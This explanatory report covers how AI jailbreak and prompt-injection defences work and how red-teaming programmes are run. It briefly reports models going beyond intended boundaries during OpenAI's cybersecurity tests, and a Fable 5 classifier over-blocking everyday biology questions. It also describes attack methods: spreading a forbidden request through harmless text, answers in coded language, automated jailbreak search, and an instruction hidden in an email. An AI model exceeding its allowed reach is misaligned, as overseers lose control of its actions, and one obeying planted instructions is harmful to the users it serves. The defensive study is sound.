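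The early version also refused far more requests than later ones. An improved version raised refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7%. It stopped over 95% of the automated attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. But people spent the 3,000 hours attacking the early version, so the results don't show how well the improved one, which uses less computation and refuses fewer requests, would resist human attackers.

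Attackers later found two general ways round this design: scattering a forbidden request through harmless-looking text, and having the model answer in coded language that a classifier checking only the answer would miss. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) responded with a classifier that checks the request and answer together. It was harder to evade but cost 50% more to run, so they looked for ways to use it less often.

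Their solution uses a probe, which is a simple formula applied to the protected model's internal activity. The probe estimates the probability of harm as σ(**w**·**a** + *b*), where **a** is the list of numbers the model has computed at some point in its answer. Training sets the weights **w** and the constant *b*, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. The model already computes **a** to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. It also averages its scores over neighbouring tokens, so one suspicious word doesn't block a harmless answer.

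In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% on to a stronger classifier. The system then combines the two scores. This works better than pairing two ordinary classifiers, apparently because a probe and a text-reading classifier tend to make different mistakes.

Anthropic paid people to attack each version. In the table, a serious failure means that one technique got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

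| Design | Relative computing cost | Serious failures found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a stronger classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

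If the other three designs had failed as often as the first, the 993,000 attempts on them would have produced about 19 serious failures. The testers found eight, so the newer designs are probably stronger, but eight failures are too few to rank the three against each other. The cost saving is much clearer. If the first design still added about 24% to the cost of running the model, the last would add less than 1%.

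Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. However, their rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073% of traffic, so most of the improvement can't have come from the new architecture.

Nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Expert testers outside the programme did find some for the version with two classifiers, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Zhu and colleagues' automated search, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, also got past the classifiers on three Claude models. The classifiers seem to hold well against people typing prompts by hand, but less well against programs that can make repeated attempts.

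### False alarms and the safety margin

When harmful requests are rare, a classifier can judge nearly all requests correctly and still be wrong about most of those it flags. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It flags 99 harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 9% of its flags are correct, even though it judges 99.9% of all requests correctly.

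This happens because harmful requests are rare. If 100,000 of the million requests were harmful, the same classifier would make 99,000 correct flags and 900 false ones. A vendor's accuracy figure is therefore not enough to predict how many innocent users a classifier will block, and a team also has to estimate how common abuse is on its own service.

The team could try to catch the last harmful request by lowering the score at which the classifier blocks. If that raised the rate of wrong flags to 1%, the classifier would block about 10,000 harmless requests, 9,000 more than before, to stop one more harmful request. That might be sensible if the harmful request were about a weapon, but not if it were for a rude limerick.

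Anthropic made this trade-off openly with Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026 that is unusually good at finding software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. It calls this a safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

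The margin also limits what some jailbreaks can achieve. Many shift the boundary only slightly, so the attacker gets answers to requests that Anthropic had blocked as a precaution, but not to the dangerous ones. Anthropic put every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June in this minor category, but one of them still led to the model's temporary withdrawal. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though that figure doesn't show how well it handles new techniques. The company acknowledged that the classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging more often, but didn't say how much more.

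Fable 5 launched with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions, including everyday ones about symptoms and laboratory results. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company rewrote the classifier's list of permitted topics and retrained it, which cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in tests. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the classifier, so professional researchers can't yet rely on the model.

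When a safeguard blocks a Fable 5 user's question, the system passes it to a less capable model. The user still gets an answer, so a false positive does less harm than it would with a flat refusal. It also helps to tell users when this happens, because otherwise they can't report mistakes. Anthropic initially hid some safeguards that limited Fable 5's use in developing advanced language models, but it told Fortune (2026) that this had been "the wrong tradeoff" and made them visible.

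Better training can't remove every false positive, because some harmless requests are identical to harmful ones. A guest who has lost her key might ask the hotel's assistant which room her husband is in, and someone stalking him might ask the same question. A classifier can't determine who is asking from the question alone, so the hotel has to find out another way. Anthropic faces the same problem with biologists and with security testers, whose daily work looks like an attack, and has started to give verified professionals access with looser safeguards.

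### How long experts take to break the whole system

The UK AI Security Institute attacks complete products with all safeguards switched on. By December 2025 it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. These jailbreaks reliably extracted forbidden information, and the answers were close in accuracy to those of a similar model without safeguards.

The time needed to break a model's safeguards had risen sharply, though. The Institute compared two leading models released six months apart. An expert broke the first model's safeguards against biological misuse in ten minutes with a technique that was already public. Breaking the second's took over seven hours and required a new technique. The Institute expects a novice would need far longer.

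That comparison involves one of the best-defended subjects. Xander Davies, who works at the Institute, gives more of its figures in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025): five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. The Institute also found that models answered some forbidden requests without any jailbreak. A trust and safety team that mostly deals with harassment or fraud should therefore not assume that its model's protections would take seven hours to break.

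The Institute doesn't expect safeguards to keep a dangerous ability out of reach forever, because the cost of building an equally capable model falls quickly. It argues that strong safeguards on the leading models give governments and companies time to prepare.

The Institute's work in 2026 shows that progress is still uneven. It and its US counterpart evaluated Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and NIST, the American standards agency, published the results. Kimi K3 was much worse than the best American models at attacking a simulated company network, completing an average of 17 of the 32 steps compared with their 28.5. But its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop software exploits.

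### What a jailbreak costs

In July 2026 the research non-profit FAR.AI estimated the cost of jailbreaks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested the same 1,500 combinations of mostly public techniques against four leading models. A program picked 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. The harmful requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives and hacking. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in any one of five subject areas.

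| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

If one model refuses an attacker, they can try another, so the weakest of these models largely determines how hard it is to get dangerous help. For a company choosing a model, the difference of more than a hundredfold is the most useful result. The scoring probably doesn't explain that difference, because human checks showed that the automated grader missed about a quarter of the successful jailbreaks and rarely counted a failure as a success.

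The dollar figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they allow comparisons between models but are not market prices. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the organisation's announcement, describes $58 as enough to extract harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every area tested. The technical report supports only the narrower claim that $58 buys a jailbreak that works reliably in at least one area. The expert's 385 jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 included none for biology, compared with ten for the previous version, Grok 4.3. The developer therefore seems to have fixed biology while leaving the other areas about as weak or weaker.

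A model that scores zero can still be vulnerable. If 0.3% of all possible combinations worked, a random sample of 1,000 would miss every one of them about 5% of the time. Timm and colleagues had over 100 million possible combinations, so 0.3% would be over 300,000 that worked. They also left out attacks that adjust to a model's replies, such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking, and tested the models only in conversation, not as agents.

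FAR.AI therefore presents its Minimal Standard for Safeguards as a minimum. A model meets it if the developer has reasonable defences against these well-known attacks, so that none of them reliably gets help with weapons or hacking. The organisation argues that any leading developer could do this, since others already use the necessary defences: classifiers on requests and answers, monitors that read the model's reasoning or internal activity, and training in which instructions to obey. The results support that argument, but more than a year of work had gone into the safeguards of the two models that withstood the attacks. The standard also covers only weapons and hacking, so the hotel couldn't use it to judge whether a model will keep a guest's room number private.

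### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models did much worse in FAR.AI's 2026 tests. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct harmful request, but gave harmful help 98% to 100% of the time in every subject once they used jailbreaks. One jailbreak had circulated on social media for the previous version and worked unchanged. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

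Six months later, FAR.AI got a similar result with Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (2026), the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests and up to 99.4% after a bypass. A company that tested either model only with direct requests would have thought it very safe.

Struppek and colleagues reached DeepSeek's model through the company's own online service, so the failure wasn't limited to downloaded copies. DeepSeek could have put classifiers in front of that service, but it can't put them in front of downloaded copies or repair the ones people already have.

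This leaves developers of open-weight models the option of making the model less capable in dangerous subjects. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability before releasing the weights. The UK AI Security Institute sees early evidence that removing harmful material from the training data can work, but it isn't yet clear how precisely developers can do this without losing useful knowledge.

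### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Training and classifiers also reduce prompt injection, but attackers who adapt to them keep finding gaps. Nasr and colleagues broke twelve published defences in 2025, and attackers had some success against every model in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran. For agents, the more dependable approach is to assume that the model will sometimes obey a planted instruction, and to limit what can happen next.

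Suppose someone emails a hotel's AI assistant with a question about parking and a hidden instruction to refund a stay. The hotel can write ordinary software that shows the assistant only the sender's booking and sends refunds only to the card that paid. The model might still follow the hidden instruction, but a thief gains little from a refund to somebody else's card. These limits make the service somewhat less convenient, since a guest whose card has expired will have to speak to a person.

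Meta's rule of two applies the same idea to a whole product. The hotel's assistant reads strangers' emails and can see guests' records, so under the rule it couldn't also send messages or change bookings without a person's approval.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025) describe six more detailed arrangements in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. All of them prevent untrusted text from choosing an important action. In the strictest, the model picks one action from a fixed list and never sees the result. The hotel's assistant could send a guest the parking page or the breakfast menu, but it couldn't answer a follow-up question about either. In another, the agent writes its plan before it reads anything from outside, then follows that plan regardless of what it reads. A third gives each document to a separate model with no tools, which may return only something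 simple, such as a number or "yes".

Even when the assistant's plan is fixed, an attacker can still change the data it uses. If a manager asks the assistant to send an invoice to the address in a guest's latest email, the email can't add a refund to the plan, but it can supply a thief's address, and the assistant will send the invoice there.

CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, addresses this gap. One model receives only the manager's request and writes a short program to find the email, extract the address and send the invoice. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the address. Ordinary software runs the program and labels every piece of data with its source and who may see it. Before each action, the software checks those labels against rules the hotel has written. If a rule forbids sending invoices to an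 address that came from an email, the software stops and asks the manager.

CaMeL enforces its rules in ordinary software, so the wording of an email can't override them. It is the closest defence against prompt injection so far to the parameterised query that fixed SQL injection. The guarantee covers actions and the movement of data, and it depends on the quality of the rules. The second model can still be misled by what it reads, so a planted review could slant a summary of kettles. CaMeL also doesn't prevent jailbreaks, because it treats the user's own instructions as trusted.

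The protection makes an agent somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for agents, CaMeL completed 77%, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. Somebody also has to write the rules. The design suits routine work better than open-ended requests such as "deal with whatever this email asks for", where the agent's actions have to depend on the email's contents.

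The large developers have adopted parts of this approach for their own agents. In December 2025, Google described its protections for the agent in its Chrome browser. A second model checks each proposed action against what the user asked for. It receives a description of the action but not the web page, so text on the page can't reach it directly. Chrome also restricts the agent to websites relevant to the task.

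OpenAI trains its browser agent against an automated attacker. In December 2025 it said that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved. Two months later it introduced a Lockdown Mode for people at high risk. This mode switches off some tools and lets ChatGPT read only stored copies of web pages. That prevents an injected instruction from sending data out through a live web request, but the user loses up-to-date pages.

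Anthropic reported that, in August 2025, attacks on a test version of its browser agent worked 23.6% of the time without special protection and 11.2% with it. By November, the rate was about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 against an attacker that adapted its attempts. Anthropic said that even 1% was a meaningful risk. The two tests used different attacks, so the figures don't measure the improvement exactly.

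### Asking a person first

Human approval can stop an action that every other layer has allowed. The hotel might let its assistant refund up to £20 on its own and require staff approval for anything larger.

Human approval works only if the person approving sees what will actually happen. A hijacked assistant could describe a fraudulent refund as "correct a billing error", so the booking software should write the approval request and include the amount, the guest's name and the card that will receive the money.

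People also stop reading approval requests when they see too many. If a receptionist handles 200 refunds a week and one is fraudulent, approving every request is right 99.5% of the time. Limiting what the agent can do can help by making most approvals unnecessary. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that confining its coding tool to certain files and network connections cut approval requests by 84% in internal use.

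Requiring users to approve actions doesn't prevent harm that involves no action. For example, a receptionist who reads a slanted summary of a guest's complaint may be misled by it without ever being asked to approve anything.

### Action against accounts

A jailbreak usually takes many attempts, and an attacker who has to make them from an account leaves a record. Anthropic's testers found one serious failure in its final system in about 198,000 attempts. A provider that notices a run of blocked requests can close the account before one succeeds. Anthropic also reviews past use for patterns that no single request would reveal.

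False positives make it risky to act on a single flag. If the classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests made each mistake independently, an innocent user who made 100 requests would have a 9.5% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095). The chance of three or more would be only about 0.015%. Requiring three flags before acting would therefore spare nearly all innocent users and still catch a persistent attacker.

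In practice, though, a classifier's mistakes aren't independent. A toxicology student will keep asking about poisons and triggering the same classifier, so the three-flag rule would treat the student much like an attacker. A person should look at the conversations before the company closes the account.

Bans have other limits. Attackers can open new accounts or steal other people's, as the Storm-2139 group did, and a ban after a prompt injection would usually block the victim instead of the attacker. Bans also work only where the developer controls access. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), a study of terrorist misuse of AI, points out that people can reach a closed model only through its developer's own interface, but can use a downloaded model without it.

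## How is a red-teaming programme organised?

A red team is a group of people or programs that a company assigns to attack its own product and find the weaknesses before anyone else does. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the name to the American military, which by the 1960s had a "red team" stand in for the Soviet Union. Computer security teams adopted the practice, and AI companies took it from them.

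Red-teaming runs in a cycle. Staff choose a feature, work out who might attack it, turn the company's policy into things they can test, pick testers, attack, record the results, fix the problems and test again. An online shoe shop that wants its assistant to issue refunds might complete one cycle in six weeks.

### Deciding what to test

Few companies can afford to red-team every small change. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 26 practitioners and participants and observations of three public red-teaming events. One interviewee, who works on AI safety in industry, said her team tested only major releases because anything more would be expensive and slow down experiments. The shoe shop's assistant is worth testing because it can now give away money, even if it runs on the same model as last year.

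The product manager first writes down which model the system uses, what text it reads, which tools it can call and what safeguards it already has. The trust and safety lead and a security engineer then write the threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they want, what they can see and do, and what they could damage.

It helps to start with the harm a product could do, then work backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's AI Red Team does this. What to test depends on both the model's abilities and its use. A small model that can't read encoded text doesn't need testing with encoded prompts, and a model that summarises patients' records can do more harm than the same model writing stories.

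For the shoe shop, the threat model might include a customer who wants a refund on worn-out trainers and a seller who plants instructions in a product page. It should also include an honest customer who asks about a late parcel and is promised money the shop won't pay. Microsoft's team plays ordinary users as well as attackers. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when a user gets it by accident than when someone works to extract it.

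Next, someone who knows the policy turns it into failures that a tester can recognise. "Handle refunds fairly" is too vague to test, so it might become "the assistant refunds an order more than 30 days old", because two people reading the same log would agree on whether that happened. Ofcom advises companies to define each harm with examples and to decide beforehand what result would mean a model is unsafe. Some harms are harder to define than others. Singh and colleagues point out that people readily agree on whether a model has leaked private information but argue about whether it has represented different views fairly.

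The test plan also has to specify how much freedom testers have. Organisers of a public event at the DEF CON hacker convention in 2023 gave participants 21 categories of harm, which helped ensure that somebody tested each one. But an interviewee who liked such lists told Singh and colleagues that people rely on them and report problems only in those categories. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) includes a sample brief with instructions to think of stereotypes about a group, hold long conversations and judge how harmful the replies are, plus hint cards for testers who get stuck. Hints help beginners, but they may lead everyone to the same few failures. The shoe shop could have testers work from a list for most of the week and try anything else they want on the last afternoon.

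### Microsoft's way of describing an attack

Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. The team describes each attack in five parts: the system under test, the actor the tester plays, the methods used, the weakness they exploited, and the impact.

| System | Actor | What the team did | Weakness | Possible impact |
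|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image generator | An ordinary user | Asked for pictures of people at work without stating their gender, 50 times per prompt | Bias in the model | Pictures that reinforce stereotypes |
| Chatbot | A user in distress | Held conversations as someone who was depressed or thinking of self-harm | Poor safety training | Harm to the user's mental health |
| Video-processing service | An attacker | Uploaded a specially made video file | An outdated video component | Access to internal systems |

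Microsoft fixed the flaw in the video case by updating the component and isolating it from the network. The flaw was unrelated to the model's behaviour, so a team that only typed prompts into the product would have missed it.

Separating the weakness from the impact helps when different people understand the harm and repair the software. A trust and safety specialist can judge how badly an answer might affect someone in distress, while an engineer needs to know whether to change the model's training, a filter or a database permission. One attack may also exploit several weaknesses, so fixing one may not be enough.

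Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple methods often work as well as attacks calculated from a model's internal workings, and sometimes better. One model usually refused typed requests for illegal content but often complied when the request appeared as text in an image. They also cite a study of 100 web pages that seemed to have evaded a phishing detector. The scammers had used tricks such as cropping or stretching a company's logo.

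This is a good reason to try simple attacks first, though Bullwinkel and colleagues are drawing on experience and don't report how often each method succeeded. The best-defended models have improved since then, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for two of them in 2026. A company that builds on a well-defended model still has to use simple attacks to test its own tools and data, because the model's developer has never seen them.

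Microsoft's red team looks for new harms and leaves standard safety benchmarks to other teams. Benchmarks use the same questions for every model, which makes comparison easy, but they only measure harms that somebody has already thought of. In one operation, the red team connected a model to speech software to test whether the combination could run a voice scam.

### Choosing the testers

Companies can use their own staff, hire experts, invite the public or use software to carry out the attacks. Each option has different strengths, and most large programmes combine several.

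| Testers | What they tend to find | Main cost | What they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Weaknesses in how the parts of a product work together | Salaries and time away from other work | Problems that colleagues have learnt to overlook |
| Contracted experts | Errors that only a specialist would recognise | High hourly fees | Harms outside their field |
| The public and crowdworkers | A wide range of everyday failures | Organising, paying and checking many people | Attacks that take patience or inside knowledge |
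| Automated attackers | Many variations on a known weakness | Computing, and people to check the results | New kinds of harm, and subtle errors |

An internal team knows the product and can inspect its code, but it may share the assumptions of the people who built it. Its job may also be narrow. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who worked in or close to red-teaming. One monitored a social media platform's automatic comments with three colleagues, each checking an assigned list of keywords. They discussed how to divide the keywords, but not whether the keywords covered the right harms.

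Subject experts are most useful as testers when a wrong answer sounds plausible. A doctor who also works on machine learning told Singh and colleagues that models can do well on medical exam questions that don't reflect how doctors practise. Ofcom reports that OpenAI invited 50 experts to test GPT-4 before its 2023 release, each for 10 to 40 hours, apparently at about $100 an hour. That comes to 500 to 2,000 hours and $50,000 to $200,000 in fees, excluding the cost of the staff who ran the exercise.

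Crowdworkers cost less per hour. In 2022 Anthropic paid 324 of them $15 to $20 an hour, and over eight months they produced nearly 39,000 attacks. Some workers saved time by writing one insulting request and resubmitting it with a word or two changed, so many of their attacks revealed little new. Feffer and colleagues found the same problem in other exercises with time limits. People kept returning to the subjects where models failed easily, so harder subjects may have gone untested.

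Members of the public also know things that a company's staff don't. At DEF CON, a community college student asked a model about her small home town in India, and it gave a general answer with no real information about the place. She could find this failure without any technical skill because she came from a place that little has been written about online.

Automated attackers can try far more prompts than human testers. In 2022 DeepMind used one language model to write test questions for another, and ran about ten times as many tests as Anthropic's crowdworkers. The results led researchers to an offensive joke that appeared hundreds of times in the training data. They recommended deleting the joke before the next training run. But a programme also needs a way to judge the replies, and a biased method can flag harmless text because it mentions Muslims, for example.

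Ren and colleagues asked 15 red-teamers about automated tools, and 11 had high hopes for them but didn't rely on the ones available. Automated attackers have improved since those interviews, as Boundary Point Jailbreaking showed. A company with a high-risk product can therefore no longer treat automated search as optional, though people still have to decide what the search should look for.

### What the open tools do

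PyRIT is an open-source toolkit that Microsoft built when its red team had more products than it could test by hand. It stores test prompts, rewrites them in different forms, carries on conversations with the system under test and scores the replies. It can also repeat a test many times to estimate how often a failure occurs.

PyRIT can use a language model to score replies. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that this works for simple questions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but is less reliable for questions about medicine or cybersecurity, so they use human specialists for those.

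Another open tool, garak, works more like the scanners that security teams run on ordinary software. It sends a model batches of prompts designed to expose known weaknesses and reports which ones succeeded. Some of its checks use fixed rules or small classifiers instead of a second language model, so repeating them after each change takes little compute.

The shoe shop could use either tool to ask for the same undeserved refund in several hundred ways overnight. Someone would still have to read a sample of the assistant's replies, because a program might miss the problem with "I'm sure we can sort that out for you", which a customer could reasonably take as a promise.

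### Recording, fixing and testing again

Testers should take notes as they work. A beginner's guide in the online publication Indicator, written by the person who built Google's Content Adversarial Red Team, recommends brief, clear notes that would let the tester reconstruct the test later. For the shoe shop, each entry would include the assistant's version, the full conversation, the log of any refund it issued, and which item in the test plan it failed.

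Grading responses only as "safe" or "unsafe" can hide useful information. Ofcom describes a five-point scale from the safety company ActiveFence that separates refusals from nonsense. A nonsense answer to a dangerous request does no harm, but the model hasn't detected the danger, and a more capable version might give a usable answer.

The team next checks whether a failure is a one-off. The guide in Indicator recommends sorting successful attacks into common types, then testing each type with more focused attacks. A person interviewed by Singh and colleagues described the same process inside a company, where someone finds something odd, colleagues look for more examples, and only then can the company decide on a policy. The same person warned that "nobody is using the red team to prove a system is safe", because proving safety requires separate measurement.

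At Microsoft the red team reports problems and the product teams fix them. Ren and colleagues found that in several Chinese organisations the same people did both. Combining the jobs saves time, since whoever found a weakness already understands it, but people may test their own repairs too gently. The shoe shop could have one tester check the repair of a problem that another tester found.

The best repair is often outside the model. If the assistant refunds orders past the refund deadline, the shop can have its refund software reject them. But repairs can cause new failures. Developers have tried to make image generators' pictures less stereotyped by adding words for different ethnic groups to users' prompts. Singh and colleagues connect this method with the pictures of multiracial Nazi-era German soldiers that Google's Gemini produced. A retest therefore has to include ordinary requests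 as well as the original attacks.

Microsoft went through several rounds of attack and repair with its Phi-3 models. OpenAI paid testers to attack GPT-5 Mini before and after it trained the model to rank instructions, so it could see how much the training helped. Many companies leave too little time for this, and Ren and colleagues found that red-teaming often takes place just before release, when the design is hard to change. One advantage of testing that late is that everyone knows what the finished product does. A company could hold a short exercise on the design and a longer one on the finished product, then study how people use it after launch.

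### How the large developers do it

OpenAI publishes the most detail about working with outside testers. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) lists several purposes for this work, including finding new risks, testing safeguards and improving the company's automatic measurements. The purpose affects which version of a model the testers get. OpenAI explains that testing an early version without safeguards can reveal what a model can do, but not whether the planned safeguards will work.

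OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) separates red-teaming, which attacks particular safeguards, from three other kinds of outside assessment. Independent laboratories run their own tests of dangerous abilities. Reviewers check OpenAI's methods when a test would cost too much to repeat. They did this for the open-weight model gpt-oss, and OpenAI changed how it ran the test in response to their comments. Specialists try realistic tasks in their own field. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, biology experts used a model that never refuses and judged how much it would help a novice.

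Some testers get much more access than an ordinary attacker. OpenAI, for example, gave the UK AI Security Institute access to unreleased safeguards, internal policy guidance and the reasoning of its monitoring models. This lets testers find weaknesses faster, but the time they take is a poor guide to how long an outsider would need.

OpenAI's outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements and need the company's approval to publish anything about unreleased models. OpenAI says it reviews what they write for confidentiality and accuracy, and that payment never depends on the results. The payment rule protects assessors from the most obvious financial pressure, but the approval rule still gives OpenAI a say over what the public learns.

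Outside testing can also create risks. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that its models' activity had gone beyond the intended boundaries during cybersecurity tests run by two partners. Such tests sometimes use models with weaker safeguards to find out what the models can do. A test plan for an agent therefore has to list what the agent must not be able to reach, and somebody has to check before testing starts that the agent can't reach it.

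Anthropic has focused much of its published work on one safeguard, the classifiers that stop Claude from helping with weapons. It has paid people to attack successive versions, so the results are unusually easy to compare, but they cover only a narrow range of harms.

Ofcom learned that exercises by Google's AI Red Team typically lasted between six weeks and three months. Google has had a separate team for harmful content. Meta used 350 people to test Llama 2 in 2023, about 20 of them its own employees. It had good reason to test heavily before release because Llama 2 was an open-weight model. These figures date from 2022 and 2023, so they show the scale of those early programmes and not how either company works today.

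### Six weeks with a shopping assistant

The shoe shop wants its assistant to answer questions about orders and to refund up to £50 without asking staff. The shop builds a test copy of the assistant with invented customers and pretend money, so a successful attack costs nothing.

| Week | Work | Who leads | Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Describe the assistant and who might attack it | Trust and safety lead, with a security engineer | System description and threat model |
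| 2 | Turn the refund and conduct policies into tests, and agree the pass marks | Policy writer | Test plan, signed by the product director |
| 3–4 | Attack by hand during the day and automatically at night | Two internal testers and a contracted fraud specialist | Attack log |
| 5 | Repair the assistant and the refund software | Product engineers | List of repairs, each linked to an entry in the log |
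| 6 | Repeat the old attacks, try new ones and decide | Internal testers, then the product director | Retest report and release decision |

The testers cover four areas: refunds the customer isn't owed, refunds to the wrong card, other customers' private details, and ordinary conversations. To test ordinary conversations, ten customer service staff each spend half a day in week 4 and another in week 6 chatting to the assistant, playing the kind of customers they normally deal with.

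Attacks stop at once if anyone gets a refund sent to the wrong card or sees another customer's address, because either failure means the engineers need to redesign the feature. Otherwise they end after week 4, if every area has had at least 40 hours and the last two days have produced no new kind of failure. If new kinds are still appearing, the launch is delayed. The testers swap areas at the end of week 3, because two days without a new kind of failure might only mean that they have run out of ideas.

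This takes about 65 person-days, excluding the engineers' repairs. Ofcom estimated 143 person-days, also without repairs, for a social media company's first exercise on eating disorder content. That included 43 for preparation, 55 for running the attacks, and 45 for analysis and the report, so a company that budgets only for the attacks would run out of money well before it had a report.

Suppose the shop's testers find that the assistant will refund four-month-old boots if the customer tells a sad enough story. The engineers make the refund software check the purchase date. In week 6, no story produces a refund, but in 6 of 200 ordinary conversations the assistant still tells the customer that a refund is on its way, which is above the shop's agreed limit of 2. The product director launches the assistant for questions about orders and leaves refunds to staff until the engineers have fixed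 the false promises.

### The strain on testers

Testing for child abuse, racist abuse or encouragement of suicide can upset testers, because they have to imagine the harm, try to produce it, read the result and then do it again. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) argues that this differs from content moderation because a red-teamer plays the abuser and helps to make the harmful material, while a moderator sees what somebody else has made.

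Red-teamers have reported guilt, nightmares, poor sleep and intrusive thoughts. In one interview study that Pendse and colleagues cite, people felt worse about themselves the better they were at the job. A virtual version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment provides indirect evidence. Participants who gave electric shocks to a computer-generated learner showed physical signs of stress even though they knew she wasn't real. The effect was weaker but still present when they communicated with her only by text.

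Nobody knows how common serious psychological harm is among red-teamers. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little research on these effects, and *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) still describes that research as limited. Participants in Anthropic's 2022 study, however, generally felt positive about the work.

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes the precautions Anthropic took for its workers after its researchers talked to trust and safety professionals. Workers received specific warnings and could preview a conversation and skip it. Anthropic paid them for their time instead of setting quotas, encouraged them to alternate with milder tasks, and gave them a shared channel for talking to each other and the researchers. It limited the riskier job of reviewing other people's attacks to a smaller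 group it knew better.

Software can reduce exposure too. Snap and the security company HackerOne blurred explicit images until a tester chose to look. Limiting hours may also improve the results. One of Ofcom's interviewees said reviewers often reach a saturation point after about 20 hours.

Pendse and colleagues suggest borrowing further measures from other professions. Actors use routines to step out of a disturbing role, so a red-teamer might keep a separate computer account for playing an abuser and log out of it at the end of a session. Managers vary therapists' caseloads, and a red-team manager could similarly rotate people between subjects. Teams could discuss how an attack felt as well as whether it worked. These ideas are sensible and mostly cheap, but the case for them rests on comparisons with other professions.

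Contract workers may get the least help despite needing it most, since many have no health benefits and have signed agreements not to discuss their work. A company can partly address this in the contract by paying for breaks and counselling, and by stating that testers may talk about their distress as long as they don't reveal what they found.

### When testing is for show

Feffer and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises, mostly by AI companies, and found little agreement about what the term meant. The exercises differed in whether testing was done once or repeatedly, and in whether testers looked for a specific danger or for any "harmful" behaviour. Only half of the exercises had public examples of what had gone wrong, and there was no standard for what a report should contain.

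Feffer and colleagues concluded that offering red-teaming as an answer to every risk "verges on security theater", a display that reassures people without making them much safer. They were criticising the claims companies and governments make for red-teaming, and they accepted that companies may do effective work in private. They also offered a list of questions to make the practice more rigorous. Before an exercise, for instance, a company should say what it is testing and what would count as success. Afterwards, it should say who will fix each problem and how anyone will know the fix worked.

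Singh and colleagues found that companies rarely told the outside testers they hired what happened to their findings. One tester heard that the company might use the team's prompts to update its filters, but never learned whether it had. Another practitioner called red-teaming a waste of time at companies that had no process for acting on the results. At the public events, participants could only test systems that companies had already built, and had no say in whether or how to build them.

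Managers can also undermine a test that is going well. One outsourced red-teamer told Ren and colleagues about generating fake reports of weather disasters. Managers at first thought the material might attract people to the product, but later became furious and ordered the attacks to stop because they wanted the defenders to win.

One practitioner told Singh and colleagues that red-teaming makes up for the lack of good ways to evaluate generative models, so waiting for a perfect method would mean releasing products with less testing. Some practitioners welcome the loose definition of red-teaming because people are still discovering what works. Others with a background in security object that much of what companies call red-teaming is routine checking they should have done earlier. They say a red team is for finding problems nobody has considered.

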